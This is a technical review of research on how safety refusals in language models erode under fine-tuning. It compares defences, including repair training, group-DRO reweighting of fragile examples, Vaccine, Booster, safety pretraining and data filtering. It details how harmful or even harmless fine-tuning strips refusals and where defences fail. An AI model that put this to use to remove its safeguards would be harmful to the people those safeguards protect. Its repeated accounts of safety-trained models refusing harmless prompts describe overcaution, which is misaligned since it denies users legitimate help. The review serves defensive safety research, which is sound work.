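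In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), the losses of a restored Qwen2.5 7B on individual harmful examples correlated at 0.996 with those of the original model. This is consistent with reactivation, but part of the correlation would appear anyway because some texts are harder for almost any model to predict.

A useful control would be to train a base model on the same single example. If it became as safe as the repaired models, the repair would not depend on anything left over from the earlier safety training. If not, that training must have left something in the repaired models that ordinary measures of refusal don't detect. In either case, success at repair is poor evidence about which examples originally taught refusal.

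### Does the repaired model refuse too much?

An ASR of 0% can also come from refusing too much. In Zbib and colleagues' experiments, ten training steps on refusals alone made some models refuse most harmless prompts. Ten epochs on a single example is also ten steps, so there is good reason to check for excessive refusal after a repair.

Zhang and colleagues' repaired models clearly don't refuse everything. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of open-ended questions, after the repair, compared with 7.15 before it. However, the researchers did not use an over-refusal test such as XSTest, and they did see over-refusal in a related experiment, where they applied the repair directly to the weights at different strengths. ASR fell sharply once the strength passed 0.8, but above 1.2 the model began to reject many ordinary requests, so the range between too little correction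 and too much was fairly narrow.

Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either. They checked general ability with MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, using software that normally compares the probabilities of the possible answers. A model can do well on such a test even if it would refuse to answer the same question in conversation. Accuracy on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, did fall after the fifty-example repair, from 66.5% to 55.8% in one fully fine-tuned Llama model and from 78.6% to 65.5% in the matching Qwen model. Training on refusals may have made these models more inclined to answer "no".

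Over-refusal can be severe where researchers have measured it. After one of the repairs that Lee and colleagues tested, the model refused 98% of harmful prompts but also 66% of harmless ones. After Xie and colleagues' ten-example safety training, which resembles a repair, their model also refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts.

Fine-tuning can also increase over-refusal before any repair. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that refused every harmful test prompt after ordinary fine-tuning, while its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. A developer therefore needs to test the model before fine-tuning, after it and after the repair, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to know which step caused the over-refusal.

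## Can alignment training be balanced in favour of the fragile examples?

Repair works only if someone controls the model after fine-tuning and notices the damage. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what happens to it afterwards, so any protection must be in the model before release. Chen and colleagues try to build in this protection during safety training by concentrating on the fragile examples, which are those the model answers harmfully at some point in a trial fine-tuning run. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, replaces the usual average loss with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO).

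### When does the average neglect a small group?

Chen and colleagues attribute uneven forgetting to "gradient starvation", in which the larger group dominates the average gradient under empirical risk minimization (ERM). If 300 of 2,000 safety examples are fragile and the rest are robust, the fragile group's average gradient has a weight of only 15% in the overall average.

The imbalance can correct itself, though. An example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about its response. If the average gradient has fallen to 0.1 in the robust group but is still 1.0 in the fragile one, their contributions are 0.085 and 0.15, so the fragile group now has more influence. ERM fits a small group poorly mainly when training stops early or when the model can't fit both groups at once. A model with 7 billion parameters can probably fit 2,000 refusals, so it isn't obvious that reweighting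 the groups would help.

### Group DRO and the need for regularization

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

An equivalent version gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts weight towards that group gradually, which makes training more stable. Group DRO predates the work of Sagawa and colleagues, who applied it to large neural networks and developed the algorithm that Chen and colleagues adapt.

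Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often did little on its own. A large network can classify every training picture correctly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Minimizing the worst group's loss, as group DRO does, can then produce the same network as minimizing the average loss, even if that network has only memorized the rare pictures. Regularization, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early, prevents such a close fit. Some examples then remain poorly fitted, and the objective determines which ones.

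This table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits that the network sorts by hair colour, and MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM / group DRO | CelebA: ERM / group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
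| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularization made ERM worse on both image tasks because it gave up the rare group to keep its average high.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the researcher chooses. On the bird pictures with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

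A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over training settings, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of birds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%), apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, there may be no fixed set of weights that produces the group DRO solution. Their convergence guarantee for the group DRO algorithm covers only convex losses.

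### How Vulnerability-Aware Alignment works

The method first splits the safety examples into a fragile group and a robust group, using a trial run on Alpaca with 10% harmful data. A developer doesn't need to know what customers will later train on, as long as the trial run exposes the same weaknesses that their training would.

Safety training then uses both groups, each starting with a probability of 0.5. Every step has four parts:

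1. A sampler chooses group i with probability qᵢ and draws a batch of examples from it.
2. The algorithm finds a small change to the weights, εᵢ = α∇ℓᵢ/‖∇ℓᵢ‖, that raises the group's loss as fast as possible. The constant α sets its size.
3. The sampler adjusts its probabilities according to the group's loss.
4. The model takes a gradient step to lower that loss.

The loss in the last two parts is

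fᵢ(θ) = (1 − λ)ℓᵢ(θ) + λℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ)

The quantity f combines the group's loss at the current weights with its loss after the harmful change. If these are 0.2 and 1.0, then f is 0.2 when λ = 0, 0.6 when λ = 0.5 and 1.0 when λ = 1. Chen and colleagues raise λ from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then to keep refusing when its weights change. At λ = 1, the method is sharpness-aware training applied to one group at a time.

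The perturbed loss may also do part of what regularization does. Even if the model fits every refusal almost perfectly, the loss at θ + εᵢ can stay high for the group whose refusals are less stable, so the sampler can still favour that group.

### One update of the sampler

The sampler wants more weight on groups with a high loss, but it also has to stay close to its previous probabilities. Chen and colleagues express this as

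maximize over q: η Σ qᵢfᵢ − Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / qᵢ_old), with Σ qᵢ = 1

where η is the step size and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives

ηfᵢ − log(qᵢ / qᵢ_old) − 1 − μ = 0

and therefore

qᵢ = qᵢ_old · exp(ηfᵢ) · exp(−1 − μ)

The last factor is the same for every group, so the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines it:

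qᵢ = qᵢ_old exp(ηfᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ_old exp(ηfⱼ)

The paper reaches the same formula, but an intermediate line has a sign error. That line minimizes η Σ qᵢfᵢ plus the divergence, which would give exp(−ηfᵢ) and shift the sampler towards the easier group. The final formula and algorithm have the correct sign.

Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. The exponentials are exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, so the new probabilities are about 0.40 and 0.60.

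This calculation uses both groups' losses, but each training step measures only the sampled group's loss. The algorithm therefore divides that loss by the probability of sampling the group and counts the other group's loss as zero. The estimate is correct on average, because a group with loss fᵢ is sampled with probability qᵢ and contributes fᵢ/qᵢ when it is, which averages to fᵢ. EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible, takes the same approach.

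| Losses the sampler observes | Values it uses | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Group two only | 0 and 1.0/0.5 = 2 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Group one only | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Sampling the easier group makes it more likely to be sampled again, which is the wrong direction. But either group is equally likely to be sampled here, and group two's probability averages 0.59 across the two outcomes, close to the 0.60 from the full calculation. The division also prevents a group from dropping out of the sampling. If group one's probability had fallen to 0.05, sampling it once would raise it to 0.28. The drawback is a lot of noise in a short training run of about 1,250 steps.

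### The other defences

Chen and colleagues compare their method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and three defences that also change safety training but treat all safety examples alike. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for two of these defences.

Vaccine changes the model's activations during training. If h is the output of an attention module and g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to h, the model has to produce the safe response from

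h̃ = h + ρ g/‖g‖

This is the most damaging shift of size ρ. It makes refusal less sensitive to the changes in activations that later fine-tuning causes.

Booster needs harmful examples as well as safe ones. It computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful answers, simulates a small step towards learning them, and computes the gradient again at the new weights (g̃_h). The model then trains with

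g_safe + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

The second term reduces the progress that a harmful step can make. If such a step would lower the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.7, Booster tries to make that drop smaller. (This λ is a fixed strength, unrelated to the schedule in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment.)

RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful content so that later training has less to recover.

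### Results on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5

Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on 2,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned all the weights for five epochs on 1,000 examples of another task (700 for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions). The harmful score is the percentage of new BeaverTails prompts that the model answered harmfully after this fine-tuning. The percentages in the column headings are the share of the fine-tuning data that was harmful.

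| Safety training | SST-2, 0% | SST-2, 10% | SST-2, 20% | AG News, 10% | GSM8K, 10% | AlpacaEval, 10% | Average of the four tasks at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.1 | 32.9 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 22.9 | 27.9 | 35.3 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 27.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 14.5 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
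| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 12.4 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment had the lowest harmful score in every column, and its average accuracy on the later tasks was about the same as SFT's (56.8% versus 56.2%). But about a quarter of harmful prompts still received harmful answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully prevent the loss of safety.

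Some of the differences are small. The paper gives the test size as 1,000 prompts, but nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 502. If the test had 502 prompts, the advantage over SFT is about 65 prompts on SST-2 and only 17 on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval difference could be chance. Each setting also has only one training run.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the paper reports harmful scores only after fine-tuning. The method may have made the model safer to begin with, helped it retain more of its safety, or both. On SST-2, its harmful score was already 10.8 points lower than SFT's when the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful. Raising the harmful share to 20% added 15.7 points to SFT's score and 13.0 to the new method's. Most of the advantage was therefore present without any harmful data, and resistance to harmful examples improved only a little.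 Testing both models before fine-tuning would show how much of the 10.8-point difference came from safety training.

The results on Qwen2.5 7B were similar. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the harmful score was 22.1 with Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, compared with 33.1 for SFT and 29.5 for Vaccine, the best of the other defences. The groups came from Llama 2. If they carry over to other models, a developer might need only one trial run for several models.

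The method needs about 1.5 times as many backward passes as SFT, compared with two times for Vaccine and three times for Booster. A perturbed step takes two passes, one to find the perturbation and one to compute the gradient after applying it. The average is 1.5 because the probability of perturbing a step rises from 0% to 100%. On average, this gives the same gradient as mixing the two losses with λ. Training took less than an hour on a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures appear to leave out the trial run, which requires an already aligned model, another round of fine-tuning and repeated tests on all 2,000 examples.

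### Do the groups account for the improvement?

Chen and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and repeated the SST-2 test with 10% harmful data:

| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
| No groups | 26.4 |
| Both groups sampled equally throughout | 28.6 |
| Fragile examples only | 29.3 |
| Robust examples only | 34.0 |
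| Ordinary SFT | 32.9 |

About half of the improvement over SFT remains without the groups, presumably because of the perturbed loss. The other half seems to come from the groups. Training on the fragile examples alone also worked better than training on the robust ones alone, even though the fragile group is smaller. This is the best evidence that the trial run identifies examples worth extra attention.

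The result for equal sampling is harder to explain. The sampler starts by choosing both groups equally often, and Chen and colleagues say it should ideally end that way too, once the model has learned both equally well. Yet sampling the groups equally throughout training gave a harmful score 8.6 points higher than the full method, and 2.2 points higher than using no groups at all. The sampler may strongly favour one group for part of training, or the runs may vary a lot by chance. Plotting the sampler's probabilities over time and repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

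The experiments also lack a version that splits the examples at random into two groups of the same sizes. Swapping 10% of the examples barely changed the result, which suggests the method tolerates some errors in the grouping. If a completely random split worked nearly as well, the benefit would have to come from the changing mix of batches rather than from knowing which examples are fragile.

Grouping examples by subject would be an alternative to the trial run. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that safety training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to attack in some categories of harm than in others. After training, a measure of the computation an attacker needed was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime. The paper suggests uneven training data as the likely cause, since some categories get more than three times as much coverage as others. Group DRO could use these categories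 directly, and the developer would know which kinds of request the training was meant to protect.

### Does the method make the groups equal?

The optimal group DRO solution does not always give every group the same objective value, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. Group DRO lowers the highest loss as far as it can, and the losses become equal only if reducing one eventually means increasing the other. For example, if one group has loss θ² and another has loss θ² + 1, the best choice for the worst group is θ = 0, which leaves the losses at 0 and 1. Similarly, a group of refusals that is hard to learn under any weights would still have a higher loss than the other groups.

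Even with equal losses, two groups of refusals can differ in how easily fine-tuning undoes them, because the loss on a refusal depends partly on how predictable its wording is. The perturbed loss is a better guide, but it covers only one direction of change for each group, and a customer's data may change the model in a different direction.

The paper does not report the groups' losses after training, or how many of the original fragile examples the new model forgets. The lower harmful scores show that the model became safer overall, but not that it became more balanced. A direct test would be to repeat the trial run on the new model and count the forgotten examples in each original group.

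### The risk of refusing too much

Chen and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so part of the lower harmful score could come from the model refusing more often in general. Their safety data also contain no harmless prompts chosen to resemble the harmful ones. Good accuracy on SST-2 or GSM8K is weak evidence against over-refusal, because a model that has just trained on film reviews or maths problems can get better at those tasks and still refuse other harmless questions.

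Refusal training can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), plain refusal training raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused from 25.7% to 78.9%. Wu and colleagues also use groups, but for a different purpose. They rewrite each harmful or harmless request in several forms, such as role-play or translation, and treat all versions of a request as one group.

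Their score s is the highest log-probability among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of answering tokens, so a positive score favours refusal. For each group, training minimizes

L_SFT + λ_g [variance of s + γ max(0, m ∓ s̄)]

where s̄ is the group's average score, m is a margin, λ_g and γ are weights, and the sign is minus for harmful requests and plus for harmless ones. The variance term makes the model treat different versions of a request alike. The other term pushes harmful groups towards refusal and harmless ones towards an answer.

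With this loss, Qwen refused 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, fewer than before training, and its refusal of rewritten harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 22.1% to 46.7%. Both terms were necessary, since over-refusal was 74.5% with the variance term alone and 48.7% with the other term alone. However, refusal of harmless prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3% for Qwen on XSTest and from 30.9% to 38.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on OR-Bench. Doubling the margin raised Qwen's OR-Bench figure to 61.3%, so the method needs careful tuning.

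These models had no later fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether the balance would last. A natural next experiment would run group DRO with four groups: fragile refusals, robust refusals, fragile answers to harmless prompts, and robust answers to harmless prompts. If the model became too cautious, the loss on the harmless groups would rise and the sampler would draw from them more often.

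The harmful score also differs from the refusal rate. Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine with Booster and fine-tuned the resulting model on harmful data. It had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation tool but refused only 20% of harmful prompts, compared with 50% for Booster alone. The ranking is unreliable because it rests on ten prompts and one run per method, and another run of the combined method refused 40%. Still, a model can stop refusing and give answers that a classifier does not flag, so developers should measure both the harmful score and the refusal rate.

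### Later tests and competing methods

No independent replication of Vulnerability-Aware Alignment appears to exist yet. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that seven similar defences applied during safety training, including Booster, mostly failed on three 8-billion-parameter models when the attacker could optimise the fine-tuning settings. They did not test Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, which aims to limit damage under fixed training settings, an easier task than resisting a determined attacker.

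Comparisons with Vaccine and Booster also depend on tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor settings can make either defence fail. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tried eight strengths for Vaccine and a grid of settings for Booster, and its own method still had a much lower attack success rate (ASR) than either.

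*OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmful score about 60% lower than competing methods, using SST-2, GSM8K and AG News. Chen and colleagues report a smaller relative reduction, 28% compared with SFT, but the comparison methods and models differ. Running both defences on the same safety examples and later data would show which one protects better.

### Robust preference training solves a different problem

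Other researchers apply the same worst-case idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with accepted response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here p_ref is the model before preference training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that model. Ordinary DPO averages this loss over all pairs.

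Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize the worst average loss over all data distributions within a certain distance of the training data. When they measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a practical approximation gives pair i a weight proportional to

exp((ℓᵢ − mean loss) / τ)

For two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69 when τ = 1, and 0.17 and 0.83 when τ = 0.5. This weighting resembles the sampler's exponential update, but it applies to individual pairs, so it needs no groups. Another version measures distance differently and adds a penalty when small changes to the data would change the loss sharply.

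The robust versions of DPO are meant to keep performing well when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it with preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO's performance fell, while both robust versions remained stable. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version with exponential weights raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the score on a multistep reasoning test from 0.44 to 0.36.

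The error guarantee for robust training also improves more slowly as data is added. In the simplified model that Xu and colleagues analyse, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) is closer to Chen and colleagues' approach because it minimizes the worst weighted combination of DPO losses from separate preference datasets. *TPO* (2026) extends robust preference training to differences between user populations and between the environments where a model operates.

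In all these methods, the preferences or conditions change while the model's weights stay fixed. Later fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that satisfies every group of users at release can still lose its refusals afterwards. Ordinary DPO offers little protection. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the refusal in a DPO-trained Llama 3.1. Xu and colleagues did not test their models after further fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the robust versions would do better.

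Giving more weight to pairs with a high loss could even weaken safety if the data contain errors. Some of OLMo 2's preference pairs rank a harmful answer above a refusal. A model that has already learned to refuse would have a high loss on those pairs, so robust training would emphasize them. Developers would need to remove or correct such pairs first. The same caution applies to fragile safety examples. A model may keep forgetting a refusal because the request was harmless and the refusal was a mistake.

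## Does safety last longer when the data come earlier or in greater volume?

Group DRO changes how much weight each safety example gets. A developer could also collect more safety examples, or include them in pretraining so that the model learns to refuse earlier. Both ideas appeal to people who think alignment is fragile because a model sees vastly more pretraining text than safety examples.

### The elasticity argument

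Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) turn this explanation into a theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if it tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further.

They treat a language model as a way to compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total over a text is the training loss in different units. Training on several datasets therefore means finding one code for all of them, and the largest dataset influences that code most.

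Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment set, and D₃ a little later fine-tuning data. According to their theorem, adding D₃ worsens the model's fit to both earlier datasets, and

change for D₂ / change for D₁ ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|

where |D| is the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining corpus is thousands of times larger than the alignment set, nearly all the damage should fall on alignment.

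The theorem assumes only two kinds of token, independent datasets, and response probabilities that follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in each dataset. Ji and colleagues name the last assumption as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Suppose pretraining contained 1,000 cases of compliance for every refusal in the alignment set. A jointly trained model would refuse about once in 1,001 requests, while a real aligned model refuses most of the time because its safety training came last. Because the theorem ignores training order, it can't be used to decide whether safety data should come earlier.

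The proof also seems to contain an error. Before D₃ arrives, the jointly trained model already minimizes |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are its average losses on the two datasets. Small changes near a minimum hardly affect the total, so

|D₁|ΔL₁ + |D₂|ΔL₂ ≈ 0

This gives the same ratio as the theorem but with opposite signs, so the fit to one dataset improves when the fit to the other gets worse. The published calculation gives both changes the same sign because it drops a term for D₁ that is as large as the one it keeps. If the datasets are independent, as the theorem assumes, the fit to the alignment data is the one that improves. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

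### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested resistance, the idea that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch and saved each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers generated by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

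Some of the differences were tiny. The smallest on safe answers from BeaverTails was 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different target texts, and the earlier models' answers may simply have been easier to predict. Measuring a separate model's loss on both sets of answers would have tested this.

In the rebound experiments, which come closer to testing volume, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The same pattern appeared when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe answers. Rebound was also stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

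Safety falls faster in a safer model partly because unsafe answers are less likely under it, so they produce larger gradients at first. This doesn't explain why the model would end up less safe. But training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards them whether or not pretraining pulls it back, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

A more direct test is to measure how close a fine-tuned model is to its pretrained version. Bach and colleagues, who drew on elasticity to select examples by gradient size, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model's KL divergence from its pretrained version was 0.51 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.68 after training on medium-gradient ones. The large-gradient examples had moved the model towards its pretrained version, but it was still much closer to the aligned one, with a divergence of 0.14.

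### Does forty times as much safety data help?

If rebound were the whole story, extra safety training would be counterproductive. The versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that Guo and colleagues trained on extra safety examples allow a test, since they all started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on HEx-PHI. These are the rates after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, with the ordinary Instruct models in the first row:

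| Additional safety examples | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| About 10,000 | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The set of 10,000 examples did better than the set of 256 in all four columns, by 26 percentage points in one and by 5 to 12 in the others. This is a modest gain for about forty times as much data, and every model still answered most of the harmful requests. The models with 256 additional examples ended up less safe than those with none, although they had started safer. This looks like rebound, but the trend does not continue at 10,000 examples.

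With LoRA, the results were mixed. After 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's ASR was 24.5% with the smaller safety set and 11.0% with the larger one, while Qwen's was lower with the smaller set (0.1%) than with the larger one (2.5%).

The two sets differed in more than volume. The larger one paired prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with refusals by GPT-4o, while the paper describes the smaller one only as "safety augmentation samples". Llama was trained on each for five epochs in batches of 20, so the larger set also led to about 2,500 weight updates instead of 65. It left the model slightly less capable too. Before the harmless fine-tuning, Llama scored 63.1% on MMLU with the larger set and 66.5% with the smaller one. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of volume. Drawing random samples of different sizes from the same 10,000 examples, and training on each for the same number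 of updates, would give a much clearer answer.

Hsiung and colleagues' largest safety set also protected their model best. Neither study suggests that a developer can make refusal last just by adding more of the same examples after pretraining.

### Safety data in pretraining

If models do fall back towards their pretraining data, a developer could try to make those data safer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to test this. Two classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They then changed the data in stages:

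- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. One example turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child.
- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why.
- Llama rewrote those dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.
- A special tag marked harmful passages. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

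All the models then had instruction tuning that included refusals, after which their ASRs were close to zero. The differences appeared after harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems:

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
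| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | About 8% |

The second row does not fit easily with a simple version of elasticity, which predicts that a model trained only on safe text will fall back to safer behaviour. That model did slightly worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The refusals and moral lessons provided examples of how to respond.

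These results don't separate timing from volume, because each stage added more safety data and the researchers didn't test adding the same refusals after pretraining. In their closest comparison, ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30% when tags were introduced only during instruction tuning and about 8% when tags were in the pretraining data. But pretraining also contained far more tagged text, so the difference could come from timing, volume or both.

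The effect on over-refusal is unclear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no apparent loss on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead used pretraining to teach a model to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each one as safe or unsafe. They inserted the label after the segment as a brief "reflection" and ended the text there if the label was unsafe. They used the same format in instruction tuning.

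For comparison, the researchers trained another 1.7-billion-parameter model with reflections only in instruction tuning. Both models stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model trained on reflections only late soon stopped producing them, while the other kept producing them for much longer. Early training also raised the share of unsafe responses the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%. Again, the early version received the relevant data sooner and also received much more of it.

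Its durability depended heavily on help from the model's provider. The main tests assume that the provider adds about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples to a customer's data and makes each response begin with a reflection. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights can't count on either measure being used.

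### When during pretraining should safety data begin?

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests timing more directly by introducing safety data at different points in pretraining. With ordinary sampling, models first given this data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, even before instruction tuning. Models given only safe text throughout were the least safe. With SafeBeam, however, introducing the data at the start worked best.

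The best time to introduce safety data therefore depends on how the model will generate its answers. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict a tag, which may benefit from as much practice as possible. For ordinary sampling, which depends on what the model tends to write, the paper suggests that training on general safe text first makes later safety training hold up better.

If safety data continued from its starting point to the end of pretraining, an earlier start also meant more of it, so volume can't explain why a later start worked better with ordinary sampling. A cleaner test would move a fixed set of safety documents to different points in pretraining while keeping the rest of the data and the learning rate at those points comparable. If the learning rate differed, documents could have a larger effect because the model was changing faster when it trained on them.

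### A model that doesn't know, and a model that refuses

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens.

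The models were tested on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous biology. On 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%; random guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, filtering lowered accuracy to about chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge or reasoning.

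This ignorance was much more durable than refusal usually is. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. That method is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text.

An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts, whereas a model that refuses already has them and only its behaviour needs to change. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting suitable text could become the main obstacle for attackers, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning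 together with a relevant passage in the prompt.

The experiment does not directly test refusal, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train these models to follow instructions or decline requests. They expect filtering to work for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. A scam email, for example, takes little specialist knowledge, so a model could learn to write one from ordinary business letters.

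They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one with filtered pretraining data and one without. After five epochs of fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant on average than the unfiltered ones, and they were more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of harmful answers. Li and colleagues also found little protection in the full SafeLM model from *Safety Pretraining*, whose ASR exceeded 75% after harmful fine-tuning, or 60% with SafeBeam. These results are compatible with the gains that Maini and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on GSM8K, since harmful examples are a much stronger attack. They suggest that pretraining on refusals protects better against accidental damage than against deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

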